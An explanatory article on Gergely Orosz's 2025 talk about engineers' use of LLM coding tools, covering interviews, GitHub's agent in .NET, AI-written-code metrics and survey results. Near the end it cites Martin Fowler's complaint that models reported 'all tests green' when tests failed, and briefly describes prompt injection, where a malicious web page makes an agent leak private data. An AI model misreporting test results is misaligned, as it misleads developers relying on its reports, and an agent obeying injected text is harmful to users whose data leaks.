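# Gergely Orosz's 2025 talk "Software engineering with LLMs in 2025: reality check"

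## What was the talk, and how did Orosz gather his evidence?

"Software engineering with LLMs in 2025: reality check" is an article by Gergely Orosz, an Amsterdam-based writer on the software industry. It grew out of a keynote he gave in London in June 2025. Both describe how programmers use large language models (LLMs), which are AI models trained on text and code that produce text and code in reply to a prompt. At the time, heads of AI companies were making very large claims for these tools, while many programmers who tried them were disappointed. Orosz asked engineers how they used the tools at work.

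Orosz was a software engineer before he began writing about the field. He built trading software at J.P. Morgan, worked on Skype, joined the travel company Skyscanner, and then managed mobile, web and backend teams at Uber. He left Uber in October 2020, after layoffs disrupted his team, and launched the paid edition of his newsletter, The Pragmatic Engineer, in 2021. The conference organiser AI Engineer says in its profile of him, *Gergely Orosz*, that the newsletter has more than a million readers.

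Orosz gave the keynote at LDX3, a conference for engineering leaders, who are likely to have a say in which tools their teams use. The events company LeadDev held the conference on 16 and 17 June 2025, after merging three earlier events into it. LeadDev's *The Festival of Engineering Leadership* advertised talks on three stages.

Orosz's talk exists in several versions with different titles. His 2025 slides are titled *Software engineering with GenAI in 2025*, with the subtitle "What works, and what doesn't?" ("GenAI" is short for generative AI). LeadDev's video page, dated 2 July, shortens the title to *Software engineering with GenAI* (Orosz, 2025). Tech Talks Weekly (2025), a newsletter that lists conference recordings, gives the length of a separate LeadDev upload of 10 August as 27 minutes and 8 seconds. Orosz's own edited cut runs to about 25 minutes, and he published it alongside the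 article roughly two weeks after the keynote. In a post on his personal blog, *Software engineering with LLMs in 2025*, Orosz (2025) pointed readers to the recording and the article under the subtitle "temperature check" instead of "reality check".

"Temperature check" describes the talk better than "reality check" because Orosz mostly had accounts of how people in the trade worked and felt, rather than a firm standard to test claims against. He accordingly concludes on the blog only that the tools are spreading and will probably change how engineers build software, but that nobody yet knows exactly how. The article includes much that the slides leave out, such as how many engineers he spoke to at the largest companies and which companies he had invested in.

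### The tools in mid-2025

Programmers at the time used LLMs mainly through autocomplete, chat and coding agents. Autocomplete suggests the next lines while a developer types, and the developer accepts or ignores each suggestion. In a chat, the developer asks a question about a piece of code or a whole codebase and decides what to do with the answer. A coding agent is an LLM run in a loop that edits files, runs commands and tests, reads the results and tries again. Orosz's slides have examples of each. Google's in-house code editor offered autocomplete and chat. Windsurf, a startup that sells an AI code editor, offered passive suggestions and an agent called Cascade.

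Agents were new. Birgitta Böckeler, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks whom Orosz also interviewed, gave a talk at the same conference called "From autocomplete to agents". Microsoft's *Let Copilot Coding Agent handle the busy work* (2025) made a similar distinction, describing an agent that went "beyond inline suggestions" to plan work in several steps and make changes across projects. A developer assigned GitHub's agent a written description of a bug or feature. The agent then worked alone in the cloud and submitted a pull request, a proposed code change that others review before it is merged. Microsoft's *How the .NET MAUI Team uses GitHub Copilot for Productivity* (2025) described one group's "dream scenario", in which somebody reports a simple problem, a team member hands it to the agent with a few tips, the agent writes the fix and the tests, the automated checks pass, and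 the team merges the result.

Orosz had seen this agent demonstrated on stage at Microsoft's Build conference a month before his talk. In *Microsoft is dogfooding AI dev tools' future*, Orosz (2025) credited the company for giving a live demonstration with real tools but found the output only "okay". The project was a small web page, the tasks were very well defined, and the presenters had rehearsed. He also complained that agents forget. After he had guided one through a database query, it retained none of that guidance for the next time.

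The three forms differ in when a human looks at the code. A developer using autocomplete sees every line as it arrives, while one using an agent may see nothing until the change is finished, and a careless reviewer can then let a mistake through. Both failures that open Orosz's article involved agents.

### Confident executives and two failures

Orosz began the article with what he called "twin extremes". He put headlines about companies with "horses in the AI race" on the bullish side, and noted that the people behind them had AI products to sell. He later cited a claim by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that AI could make engineers ten times as productive. In his report from Build, Orosz had cited a similar forecast from Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who expected AI systems to work at the level of a junior engineer by 2026.

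On the other side, Orosz described two embarrassments. In January 2025 a team found that Devin, an agent marketed as the first "AI engineer", had introduced a bug that generated millions of events in PostHog, an analytics service, and led to a $733 bill. Orosz held the developer who accepted the code responsible, but added that a tool with untrustworthy output was nowhere near taking engineers' work. His criticism is fair, but the evidence is limited. The incident shows that somebody still had to read the agent's output, though a single bug can't show how often Devin wrote bad code. The sum was also small, and human programmers cause surprise bills too.

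The second, larger case involved .NET, Microsoft's platform for building and running software, whose core repository holds about 14 million lines. On 19 May 2025, the day GitHub's agent became available, the .NET team began giving it tasks in that public repository. Orosz said that the agent added tests that failed, and that engineers eventually gave up on several of its pull requests.

LeadDev's *Is GitHub's coding agent your newest junior dev?* (2025) followed one of these attempts. A search pattern made the .NET code read past the end of a text and crash. The agent added a check that stopped this crash and wrote tests for the check, but it did not find out why the code read past the end. Stephen Toub, a .NET developer, pressed it to look for the underlying cause, without much success. The team closed the request unmerged after the agent failed to get access to the components it needed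 for building and testing. LeadDev also described a successful documentation update from the same period. The agent found and revised the three relevant files, and people corrected some grammar and a wrong date before merging.

Ten months later Microsoft published an explanation with figures, *Ten Months with Copilot Coding Agent in dotnet/runtime* (Microsoft, 2026). According to Microsoft, the team had switched the agent on without any preparation. The team had written no build instructions, and a firewall blocked the downloads that a build requires, so the agent was "writing code it couldn't compile". Outsiders left so many hostile comments on one pull request, about reading the Unicode version on Apple's iOS, that the conversation had to be locked.

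The agent did poorly at first, but better than the mocking comments suggested. Microsoft calculated a success rate by dividing merged pull requests by all those merged or closed. In May 2025 the team merged ten of the agent's first 24 requests, a rate of 41.7%, compared with 87.1% for Microsoft's own engineers over the ten months. The agent's rate was 38.1% for requests from before the first setup changes and 69% for later ones. In the most recent quarter it was about 71%.

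Microsoft attributes the improvement mostly to preparation and less to better models. The timing supports this, since the rate had already reached 69% in June. But June had only 13 requests, and the rate fell back to around 60% from August to October. Over the same months, the team was also learning which tasks to give the agent, and newer models came out. Microsoft also sells the agent, though anyone can check the count because the repository is public. The .NET episode looks like good evidence of what happens when a team uses an agent in a difficult codebase where it can't build or test, but it is weak evidence of what the agent could do if it could.

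### Whom Orosz asked

Orosz wanted to know what was typical between these extremes. In the weeks before the keynote, he asked engineers one question: "How are you using AI tools at your company?" He sorted the answers into four groups.

The first group was startups that sell AI tools to developers: Anthropic, Windsurf and Cursor. The answers came mostly from the companies' teams, speaking about their own products, and Orosz doesn't say how many people he spoke with. For Big Tech, he spoke with five engineers at Google and six at Amazon, and he doesn't name them. At least one item about Google in the slides is second-hand, from a former employee passing on what friends in operations had said.

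The AI startup group has two companies, both building AI products for customers other than developers. They are incident.io, whose software helps companies deal with outages, and a biotech firm that designs proteins and asked Orosz not to name it. The last group consists of well-known programmers with long careers. The slides profile four of them: Armin Ronacher, Peter Steinberger, Simon Willison and Böckeler. Kent Beck and Martin Fowler, two veteran authors on programming methods, appear towards the end. Orosz calls this group "independent" in the slides, but the article's word, "seasoned", is more accurate because Böckeler and Fowler both work for Thoughtworks.

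Leaving aside the AI tool startups, this comes to about twenty people.

Orosz also had a financial interest in two of his sources, and the article discloses both. He is an investor in incident.io. He was an investor in and adviser to DX, which sells tools for measuring developer productivity and whose unpublished survey supplied the talk's only large-sample figures. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Ethics Statement* says he typically invests $5,000 to $15,000. It adds that he accepts no payment for writing about a company, pays his own way to company events and holds no shares in listed technology firms. He sells sponsorship for his podcast, *The Pragmatic Engineer*, but gives sponsors no say in the content. The podcast's listing shows DX as a partner on one episode.

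In September 2025 the software firm Atlassian agreed to buy DX, one of Orosz's investments, for about $1 billion, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Atlassian to acquire developer productivity platform DX for US$1 billion* (2025). The Pragmatic Engineer's *Investing and Advising* now lists DX among Orosz's exits, along with Graphite, a code review company that Cursor bought. His stake in incident.io is still active.

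Orosz's investment in incident.io seems more awkward than his connection to DX. The sample included only two AI startups, and the one he had invested in gave the enthusiastic account, while the other gave the unenthusiastic one. There is little sign that the DX connection led him to exaggerate. DX earns money when employers want to measure the effect of AI, whether that effect is large or small, and the figures he took from it were far below what executives were claiming.

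### What the interviews can show

Twenty conversations are enough for some purposes. One engineer's account of a working use of an agent, if detailed enough, shows that the use exists, and a second account adds little. Interviews are also a good way to learn how one team fits a tool into its work and why another dropped one. The biotech engineers, for example, had tried LLMs but found it faster to write correct code themselves than to review and fix the models' code. In a usage statistic, they would appear as non-users, with no reason given.

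These conversations can't be used to estimate how common something is. Orosz reports that around half of the six Amazon developers he spoke with, or about three people, really liked the latest version of the company's coding assistant. Even if he had picked the six at random from all of Amazon's developers, the true share could be anywhere from about 12% to 88%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Instead, he spoke with people who were willing to talk to a journalist about AI tools, and he worded his question as if they already used some.

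The sample probably leaned towards good news because Orosz relied on people who were willing to talk. The biotech firm wanted anonymity because it felt pressure not to appear "anti-AI", especially as its own business depends on AI. Other companies in that position may have preferred to say nothing, while staff at Anthropic or Cursor had good reason to talk. Orosz knew that his cases were not typical and, drawing on the DX survey, told the London audience that most of the stories they had just heard were "above the median". AI Engineer (2026) gives a similar caution in its summary of a talk he gave the following year, noting that his conversations with engineers at Meta "do not represent all of Meta".

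The size of the gain is even harder to determine from interviews. An engineer who feels twice as fast has no record of how long the same task would have taken without the tool. The percentage of a codebase that an AI tool wrote doesn't measure the gain either, because it leaves out the time people spent prompting, reviewing and correcting. Measuring the gain requires a comparison, ideally between the same kind of work done with and without the tool.

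Counts can also mislead, as the .NET figures show. Microsoft found that 112 of the 253 closed agent pull requests had lapsed because nobody reviewed them within 30 days. An AI model that sorted the closed requests classed only 41 as taking a wrong approach. In another case, the agent changed how .NET reads certain search patterns, exactly as requested, but had to alter existing tests to do it. The reviewing engineer realised from those tests that the old behaviour was deliberate. He closed the request, so it counted as a failure, but he estimated that the agent had saved him several hours.

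## What did engineers at AI companies, Google, Amazon and startups report?

Among the AI tool startups, Anthropic told Orosz that 90% of the code in Claude Code, its coding agent, now came from Claude Code itself. Windsurf said its agent and autocomplete together wrote about 95% of its code, while Cursor's engineers estimated 40–50% for theirs. Some people outside engineering used the tools too. Orosz added in the article that Windsurf's head of partnerships had used the company's editor to build a quoting system that replaced an outside supplier's product.

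Each figure is the share of code written by AI. The figures show that engineers at these companies used the tools heavily, but they don't measure how much more the engineers got done.

### How companies count AI-written code

Of the three, only Windsurf has a formula that is easy to inspect. Cognition, the company behind Devin and now Windsurf, explains it in *Percentage of Code Written*. Each time a developer commits code (saves a finished change to the project's history), the software counts the new bytes from accepted AI output (W) and the new bytes the developer typed (D). The AI share, as a percentage, is 100 × W / (W + D). If the developer retypes part of an AI suggestion, that part counts towards D. Large pastes and moved files count towards neither.

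Until 12 June 2025, four days before the London conference opened, Windsurf left its agent's edits out of this calculation, and most customers saw shares of 30–50%. Once it included them, Cognition told customers to expect 85% or more. The figures jumped overnight without any change in how developers worked. Orosz doesn't say how Cursor's engineers reached their estimate, so the gap between Cursor and Windsurf may come from how each company counts as much as from the tools.

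AI can write a high share of the code and still save little time. Suppose a change needs 950 lines of routine code, which would take a developer an hour to type, and 50 lines of difficult logic, which take four hours. If the tool writes all the routine lines, the AI-written share is 95%, but the job still takes four hours instead of five, plus the time to read the 950 lines. Cognition concedes that routine code often outweighs the core logic by ten or a hundred to one, and that its formula counts documentation as code and doesn't subtract AI-written code that someone later deletes. It says customers generally report an overall gain of about half the share, or 45% for a share of 90%. That claim is secondhand and comes from a company selling the product, and no fixed ratio could hold for both routine and difficult work.

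The share of code written by AI also depends on which code is counted. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and he later said that this had come true inside his company. A little over seven months after the prediction, Redwood Research disputed this in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, based partly on private conversations with employees. It estimated that AI wrote about 50% of merged code on average, and 90% on a minority of teams. Including scripts that are run once and thrown away would bring the average closer to 90%. The Claude Code team may well have been right about its own product in June, but its figure didn't describe the whole company. Redwood Research also guessed that even a true 90% would make engineers less than twice as fast, because when code is easy to produce, people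 produce a lot that has little value.

### Why the companies that build the tools are unusual

An engineer at Cursor who dislikes how Cursor behaves can change it. Engineers at AI tool startups also test their products by using them every day, and their employers want them to. Their codebases can be young. Anthropic first released Claude Code in February 2025, so its developers were using it on a recent program they knew well, unlike the 14 million lines of .NET.

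The people may differ as much as the setting. Third Bit's *Twelve Ways to Be Wrong About AI-Assisted Coding* (2026) warns that early adopters tend to be keener to experiment and are more likely to be high performers already. It cites a two-year study of GitHub's Copilot at a large IT organisation, where the developers who adopted the tool had been more active than their colleagues before it arrived.

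A broader sample gives a much lower share of AI-written code. Reock (2026), in *AI-assisted engineering*, reported 27.4% across the customers of DX, the company that supplied Orosz's survey data, from October 2025 to February 2026. DX asked developers how much of their merged code AI had written, excluding code that people had substantially rewritten. That exclusion probably explains some of the gap with Windsurf's 95%. Occasional use can't explain it, because even developers who used AI every day reported only 30.8%. The estimates are also rough, since developers with no recorded AI use still put their share at 22%. Reock interprets this as use of tools their employers didn't know about, but some developers may have guessed badly.

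The share kept rising at Anthropic. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* put it above 80% of merged code in May 2026. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had given a similar figure for OpenAI in April, but his figure included code that a person and a model had written together. Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026 and said in its prospectus that Claude had made more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Montoro (2026) pointed out in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* that the prospectus doesn't define a contribution, which could be a single line or a whole set of changes. The prospectus also doesn't give the proportion of Claude's code that reached users without human edits.

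The missing definition matters because, according to the same filing, the average engineer's daily code for July to September was more than 45 times the 2024 level. If people had still written a tenth of that, each engineer would have been typing four and a half times as much code as in 2024, when they wrote nearly all of it themselves. That is hard to believe of engineers who, according to the filing, increasingly direct and review. For hand-written code to have stayed level, Claude's share would need to be about 98%. Either "more than 90%" is a considerable understatement, or the two figures count different things.

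Anthropic had already warned that an earlier eightfold rise in lines of code almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Writing code is also only part of the job. In September 2026, when Claude was writing nine-tenths of the code, KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reported that Claude led about a quarter of model-building work.

### Google

Google's engineers described slower and more cautious progress. The company builds almost all its developer tools itself, and it had added AI to the ones engineers already used. These included Cider, its editor; Critique, its code review tool, where an LLM commented on changes; and Code Search, where engineers could ask an LLM about the codebase. Engineers could also load product requirements into NotebookLM, which answers questions about documents, and use an LLM to search the company's internal knowledge.

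A former Google engineer told Orosz that usage had been disappointingly low a year earlier, even for simple jobs such as writing documentation. A current engineer said that Google wanted to get its coding tools right the first time so that engineers could trust them. That seems sensible for tools used in code review, because engineers who see enough bad comments will stop reading any of them.

Another engineer was less charitable about the many AI tools that individual teams at Google were building. The engineer said they were appearing everywhere because "that's what leadership likes to see these days" and, speaking cynically, because they helped teams get funding. If so, the number of tools is weak evidence of how useful Google's engineers found them. The spending could still be justified. Orosz argued that NotebookLM had begun as one such project and that Google can afford to fund hundreds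 and keep the few that succeed.

A former Google employee said the company's site reliability engineers, who keep services running and respond when they fail, were preparing for ten times as many lines of code to reach production. Writing code would no longer be the slow step, but people would still have to review each change, and machines would have to build and test it. More releases would also go out. Unless the new code had fewer faults per line than the old, engineers on call would face about ten times as many faults.

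Code review is likely to suffer first, because it depends on people's attention. Dubach cites measurements that the analytics company Faros AI made in June 2025, the month of the talk. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, the average request grew by 154%, and review time rose by 91%. The first two increases together would give reviewers roughly five times as much code to review.

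### Amazon

Amazon pushed its developers harder to use its own coding assistant, Amazon Q Developer. It gave all of them free access to the paid version, and managers and senior engineers kept reminding them to use it. The assistant had been a disappointment since its launch about two years earlier, and Orosz gathered that this was because it relied on Amazon's in-house model. Amazon ended that reliance in April 2025. About half of his Amazon sources liked the new version. They found it good for work with AWS, Amazon's cloud platform, and better than other models at handling Amazon's codebase, on which the company had trained some internal models.

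Orosz heard mixed reviews from customers outside Amazon, who don't have those internal models. They also found the tool best for AWS work but often complained that its autocomplete was slow, and some companies that paid for it were looking at faster products such as Cursor. So Amazon's engineers probably liked the tool partly because it fit Amazon's systems, an advantage that would not carry over to another company.

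Amazon's official claims were much larger. AWS says AI saved the company 4,500 developer-years on large-scale changes to its software, such as updating the components that thousands of services depend on. The claim and the interviews can both be right, because such updates repeat the same well-defined job many times. According to AI Engineer (2026), Clare Liguori, a senior principal engineer at AWS, put her own gain from autocomplete and chat at only 10–20%, before Amazon's pilots with newer ways of working began to show far larger gains.

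Amazon relies heavily on written documents, and its developers also used Anthropic's Claude to help write them. These included the mock press release and list of questions and answers that a team prepares when it proposes a product, as well as feedback on colleagues' performance. This worried Orosz because writing such a document forces its author to think, whereas an LLM can turn a short prompt into several pages. He made an exception for self-reviews, where a model can usefully summarise six months of pull requests and tickets.

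His worry is reasonable, though he had no evidence that anyone at Amazon was thinking less. It applies most to documents meant to help people reach a decision. A summary of finished work carries less risk because the thinking is already done. Amazon has since gone further in this direction. In an undated job advertisement, it describes a project to help employees create the monthly and quarterly business reviews that teams across the company write.

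### MCP and Amazon's old rule about interfaces

Amazon's developers were especially pleased with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI models use outside tools and data. Anthropic released it in November 2024, and OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had adopted it by April 2025. Thousands of MCP servers were active by the time of the talk.

An MCP server is a small program that sits between an AI application and some other system. Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix the bug in ticket 4127:

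1. The agent's software connects to the MCP server for the ticketing system and fetches a list of the actions on offer, such as "read ticket" and "add comment", with a plain description of each.
2. The software passes this list to the model along with the developer's request.
3. The model can't open the ticketing system itself. It replies with a structured request to use "read ticket" on number 4127, and the software sends that request to the server.
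4. The server gets the ticket from the ticketing system and returns its text, which the software adds to the material the model is working from.
5. The agent changes the code and runs the tests. The model then asks for "add comment" in the same way, and the server writes the result on the ticket.

A shared standard saves a lot of duplicated work. If a company has five AI applications and 200 internal systems, connecting each pair separately takes 1,000 connectors. With MCP, each application supports the standard once and each system needs one server, for 205 implementations in total.

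Amazon had a head start because its systems already had APIs, interfaces that other programs can use. Former Amazon engineer Steve Yegge recalled that around 2002 Jeff Bezos ordered every team to make its data and functions available through APIs and banned all other communication between teams' programs. (One slide reads "API-first since 2022", a slip for 2002.) An MCP server for a system with an API mostly translates the model's requests into calls that the API already accepts. One engineer said that most internal tools and websites already had MCP support, so developers could automate work involving tickets, email and much else.

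Orosz thought Amazon was probably the world leader in using MCP at scale, but this was a guess, since he had spoken with engineers at only one other company of comparable size. He also called the step from API to MCP server "trivial". A basic server is easy to make, but a good one takes some design. A write-up on DEV Community, a site for programmers, describes a talk by two AWS engineers, Paul Vincent and Laith Al-Saadoon, who build each tool around a whole task instead of copying an API one call at a time. A programmer learns once which calls to make and in what order, whereas a model with only the separate calls has to work that out each time.

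### Two startups with opposite results

Lawrence Jones, an engineer at incident.io, a company Orosz had invested in, said his team was "massively into using AI" and shared tips in a Slack channel. He said Claude Code had made the biggest difference. When he checked the day before answering Orosz, the entire team was using it regularly, though Anthropic had first released it, as a preview, only that February.

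The biotech firm had a few dozen engineers building machine-learning and numerical software. They had tried Cursor and other tools and kept very few. They had little more success with an AI code reviewer, because about 90% of its comments were unhelpful, though the rest were good. Automated review has since improved. By mid-2026 Anthropic had Claude check every proposed change to its code, and calculated that such checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its Claude website. That figure doesn't show how many of the reviewer's comments were useless, which was the biotech engineers' complaint.

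One of the firm's engineers said that uv and ruff, two ordinary programming tools, had helped far more than AI. Engineers use uv to manage Python projects and ruff to scan Python code for mistakes. Ruff runs 10 to 100 times faster than older tools of its kind. Both tools speed up tasks engineers do many times a day, without producing code that somebody then has to check.

The engineers' main objection, that checking and fixing a model's code took longer than writing their own, comes down to a simple condition. A tool saves time on a task only if

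prompting + reviewing + fixing < writing the code by hand.

Work with AWS suits this test well, because a developer writing by hand spends much of the time looking up names and settings, and mistakes often show up quickly. In contrast, an expert writing a short piece of numerical code has little typing to save and needs to check every formula.

The engineer who spoke to Orosz guessed that the biotech firm "might just be in a weird niche", and Orosz largely agreed. A developer quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?* offers some support for this, calling the abilities of LLMs "super spiky", strong where there is plenty of clean training data and poor at low-level work such as programming graphics chips. The programming language is unlikely to be the problem, though, because the firm worked in Python, which Reock lists among the languages where developers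 save the most time.

Another possibility is that agents do best when their mistakes are caught quickly and automatically. Reock suggests this as a reason for the large savings in Rust, whose compiler gives detailed error messages. A numerical program can produce a wrong answer without reporting an error, so this explanation would fit the biotech case. But it is also a guess, because Orosz doesn't report how thoroughly either startup tested its code.

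The two teams may also have been judging different products. Orosz names Cursor among the tools the biotech firm tried, but not Claude Code, which Jones credited with the biggest change at incident.io.

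## Why were executives and veteran engineers more enthusiastic than many working developers?

Orosz expected AI companies to praise their own tools, Big Tech to invest in them and startups to experiment. He paid more attention to engineers with long careers who had no AI product to sell but were having success with the tools. In the article, he added that most of these engineers had doubted the tools until very recently.

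### What the veterans said

Armin Ronacher, who created the Python web library Flask and was the first engineering hire at the monitoring company Sentry, fits that description best. He told Orosz that Claude Code had become "shockingly good", and that using LLMs extensively had got him over the "hurdle" of not accepting them. In *AI Changes Everything*, Ronacher (2025) wrote that he wasn't really programming any faster, but felt he had gained 30% more time in his day. He could read a book or take his child to the playground while the agent worked.

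Peter Steinberger, who founded the software company PSPDFKit and sold his shares in 2021, made a far larger claim, telling Orosz that a capable engineer could produce 10–20 times as much as before. He also said that the tools suddenly "just work" and that programming languages mattered less because switching was so easy. In *Finding My Spark Again*, he describes feeling "very broken" after the sale and later rediscovering his pleasure in building things.

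At that rate, an engineer would finish a year's work in two and a half to five weeks. Orosz didn't say what Steinberger counted as output or how he compared it. The comparison is especially unclear because Steinberger had only just gone back to regular coding. His figure matches or exceeds Sam Altman's tenfold claim.

Simon Willison, an independent engineer who co-created the web framework Django, said that coding agents now actually worked. In the previous six months, he said, better models had turned them from "fun toy demos" into something useful every day.

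Birgitta Böckeler of Thoughtworks was more interested in how programming itself was changing. Programming has usually advanced by moving up a level of abstraction, so that one line of code replaces many simpler instructions. Böckeler called LLMs a "lateral move" rather than the next level up, because a developer can describe something loosely in plain English and get code at any level, from a simple app builder down to Assembly, which is close to the processor's own instructions.

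Martin Fowler compared the size of the change with the move from assembler to the first high-level languages. Later languages and frameworks made programmers more productive, he said, but didn't change the nature of programming as much. But in an essay quoted in duncan.dev's *LLMs bring a new nature of abstraction*, Fowler says he could compile a Fortran function a hundred times and get the same bugs, whereas the same prompt can produce different code each time. Neither he nor Böckeler told Orosz how much faster anyone would work.

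Kent Beck said he was having more fun than at any time in 52 years of programming. He compared the effect of LLMs to that of microprocessors, the internet and smartphones. He said programmers should try things they had avoided as too expensive or hard, because many of them had become "ridiculously cheap".

### How an agent corrects its own mistakes

Ronacher and Willison both pointed to the agent's ability to run code and respond to the result. Suppose a bill-splitting app rounds each share to the nearest cent, so three people splitting €100 pay €33.33 each and leave the bill one cent short. A developer asks an agent to fix the bug, and the project has a test that splits €100 three ways and checks the total.

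1. The agent finds the relevant function and edits it to round every share up.
2. It runs the test, which fails with the message "expected 100.00, got 100.02".
3. The agent's software passes this message back to the model.
4. The model produces a revised version that rounds every share down and, if any money is left over, adds one cent to the first share.
5. The agent runs the test again. The shares are now €33.34, €33.33 and €33.33, so the test passes and the agent stops.

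A developer using autocomplete would have had to notice and correct the first mistake. But the finished code is still wrong. When three people split €200, rounding down gives €66.66 each and leaves two cents, but the code adds back only one. The project has no test for €200, so the agent never gets an error message. Asking the agent to write more tests may help, but if the model has misunderstood the task, the tests can repeat the misunderstanding.

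Willison (2026), in *My fireside chat about agentic engineering at the Pragmatic Summit*, has agents write a test before the code, and then has them start the program and try it out, because software can pass every test and still fail to start. Trying the program often turns up bugs that the tests missed. Developers also need to check the results themselves. Fowler (2025), in *Some thoughts on LLMs and Software Development*, complained about getting "all tests green" from models when he could run the same tests and see failures.

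The loop predates mid-2025. In *Learnings from two years of using AI tools for software engineering*, Böckeler (2025) dates Aider, the first such tool she saw, to May 2023, and says Cursor and Windsurf added agents around November 2024. So the loop can't by itself explain why veterans became enthusiastic in spring 2025, and Willison's emphasis on better models seems right. But Böckeler thought people still underestimated the tools around the model. Models and tools improved at about the same time, so it's hard to say how much each contributed.

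### How much weight their enthusiasm deserves

Orosz was right that people who know a trade well and gain little by praising a tool are better witnesses than the people selling it, but his group included fewer converts than he suggested. Willison had spent about two years working with LLMs by 2024. Böckeler had held a full-time role in AI-assisted software since July 2023 and had found even early autocomplete useful. Steinberger's story is mostly about getting back to programming. Apart from Ronacher, Fowler is the clearest former doubter. *Cycles of disruption in the tech industry* (Orosz, 2026) quotes him as saying that GitHub Copilot had left him "pretty unimpressed" about a year and a half earlier.

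The six also influenced one another. Fowler credits Böckeler with the idea that programmers are moving "sideways into non-determinism". In *A Year Of Vibes*, Ronacher (2025) writes that "Peter", almost certainly Steinberger, got him hooked on Claude. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than six independent discoveries would be.

Some also had a professional interest in AI. Böckeler and Fowler work for a consultancy whose clients want advice on it. Ronacher was starting a company and acknowledged he might have personal reasons for optimism. *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg* (Mijares Torres, 2026) reported that Steinberger joined OpenAI in February 2026. He said at the time that he wanted to bring agents to everyone. He joined eight months after the talk, so the job isn't evidence of a conflict of interest when he spoke to Orosz, but he is no longer independent.

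The veteran engineers' choice of work is a bigger problem for Orosz's argument. An engineer starting a personal project can pick a language the model handles well, write tests from the start and abandon any idea that goes badly, while a developer maintaining a bank's payment system can do little of that. Beck and Fowler themselves discussed how much worse AI tools worked on large, complex codebases than on new projects.

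Orosz also chose well-known people who were already talking about AI in public. A veteran who had tried an agent for a week and gone back to coding without one would have been harder to find. Orosz liked the tools himself, and in a post that Willison (2025) quoted that April, he called them "a massive multiplier for experienced devs".

The interviews are good evidence that skilled engineers could do useful work with agents on projects they controlled. They don't show that the benefit depends on experience, or that an ordinary team would get it. In December 2025, Ronacher wrote that he had only "vibes" to support his preference for Claude, and that many people praising AI products online had a financial interest in them.

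### Why leaders were keener than engineers

Orosz asked in the talk why founders and CEOs were so much more excited than engineers, but left the question open. He cited the founder of Warp, an AI-powered command-line startup, who had publicly asked for help overcoming developers' reluctance. The founder's interest in selling a product can't be the whole explanation, because executives such as a bank's head of technology usually have no such product to sell.

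Thomas Dohmke, GitHub's former chief executive, described technology chiefs, some of them at large banks, who had started coding again, using agents (Orosz, 2026, *The Future of Software Engineering with AI*). They would set an agent a task in the evening, look at the result in the morning and tell it to continue. After two weeks, they decided that their whole organisation had to change, and told staff they didn't want to hear any excuses.

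These executives were testing agents on side projects, much as the veterans did. A new app has no old code to break and no customers yet. The engineers working for these executives had to change existing systems and deal with the consequences of any mistake. The enthusiasts and the working engineers could have disagreed about the tools even if each group judged them accurately from its own experience.

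Executives and developers may not have had the same tools. Atlassian's technology chief, Rajeev Rajan, said he had bought his own laptop over the holidays and installed Claude Code on it, partly because company IT rules can prevent people from installing software. Few employees have that option for work code. Orosz (2026) found in *The impact of AI on software engineers in 2026* that some companies paid $100–200 a month per engineer for AI tools, while others would pay no more than $20. Leaders at small and mid-sized companies seemed less worried about exceeding the budget than engineers were about using up their share.

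In *Software Engineering + AI*, a conversation with AI Engineer founder swyx, Orosz described a technology chief at a Dutch online retailer who complained in late 2025 that engineers hardly used their AI subscriptions (Orosz and swyx, 2026). Orosz thought the engineers had a point, because the tools of the time were "mildly useful, if that even" on existing code. Meanwhile, leaders could see that Anthropic was writing more of its code with Claude and that its revenue was soaring. Orosz warned that they might be confusing correlation with causation.

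### Why theory was a poor guide

Orosz also wondered why developers found it hard to get excited about LLMs before using them. Willison told him that starting with the theory "will hold you back". This is strange advice for programmers, who usually benefit from knowing how their tools work, as when understanding a compiler can help them write faster low-level code. But understanding how an LLM predicts text doesn't tell a developer which jobs to give it or how much background to include. Willison said in 2024 that he was still changing his own methods after two years.

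The bill-splitting example suggests another reason. Someone who knows that an LLM produces likely text, which may be wrong, will reasonably expect faulty code. That is true of the model's first attempt, but an agent can also test the code and reject it if it fails. People who consider only the model overlook this testing, which Ronacher said had changed his mind.

Early use can also mislead people. Fowler said that if his first experience of Copilot had been his only one, he would have dismissed AI as he had dismissed blockchain. Böckeler warns of the opposite mistake, trusting confident answers too much after a few successes. She has caught herself trying to rescue large pieces of AI-written code that she should have thrown away.

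Willison's remark is good advice for beginners, but it doesn't address the doubts of sceptics who have already tried the tools, such as the biotech engineers Orosz interviewed. Theory is also essential for security. An LLM can't reliably separate its instructions from the other text it receives, so a malicious web page can make an agent leak private data. Willison coined the term "prompt injection" for this attack.

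### The 2026 survey and pressure to use AI

Orosz (2026) compared leaders and engineers more broadly in *AI Tooling for Software Engineers in 2026*. He surveyed his readers early that year and received 906 responses, 55% from engineers and 34% from engineering leaders. The median respondent had 11–15 years of experience. Leaders were more positive about AI than engineers were. About 95% of respondents used AI tools at least weekly, and 55% regularly used agents.

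Engineers at staff level and above, the ranks beyond senior engineer, used agents the most, with 63% using them regularly. Team leads and engineering managers used them the least, at 46%, so heavy use is unlikely to explain why leaders were more positive.

Respondents with a negative view of AI barely used agents. Orosz suggested they might be missing out on what the technology could do, but also asked whether the link was causal. It is just as plausible that they tried agents, got poor results and largely stopped using them. A survey taken at one moment can't show which explanation is right.

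The respondents were also readers of a newsletter that covers AI heavily, and they chose to answer a 10–15 minute survey (Orosz and Elin, 2026), so the 95% figure probably overstates weekly use in the industry. The comparison between ranks is more useful because everyone came from the same readership, although the most enthusiastic people in each rank may still have been the most likely to respond.

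The written answers suggest that temperament mattered as well as rank. Those Orosz calls "shippers", who most enjoy getting products out quickly, were by far the most enthusiastic. "Builders" liked using AI for long but technically easy changes and for small bugs that had never seemed worth the time, but they reported more drawbacks. If executives mostly see how quickly a product ships, their view of AI will naturally be closer to the shippers'. *AI's impact on software engineers in 2026* (Orosz, 2026) also lists unrealistic business expectations among the common complaints.

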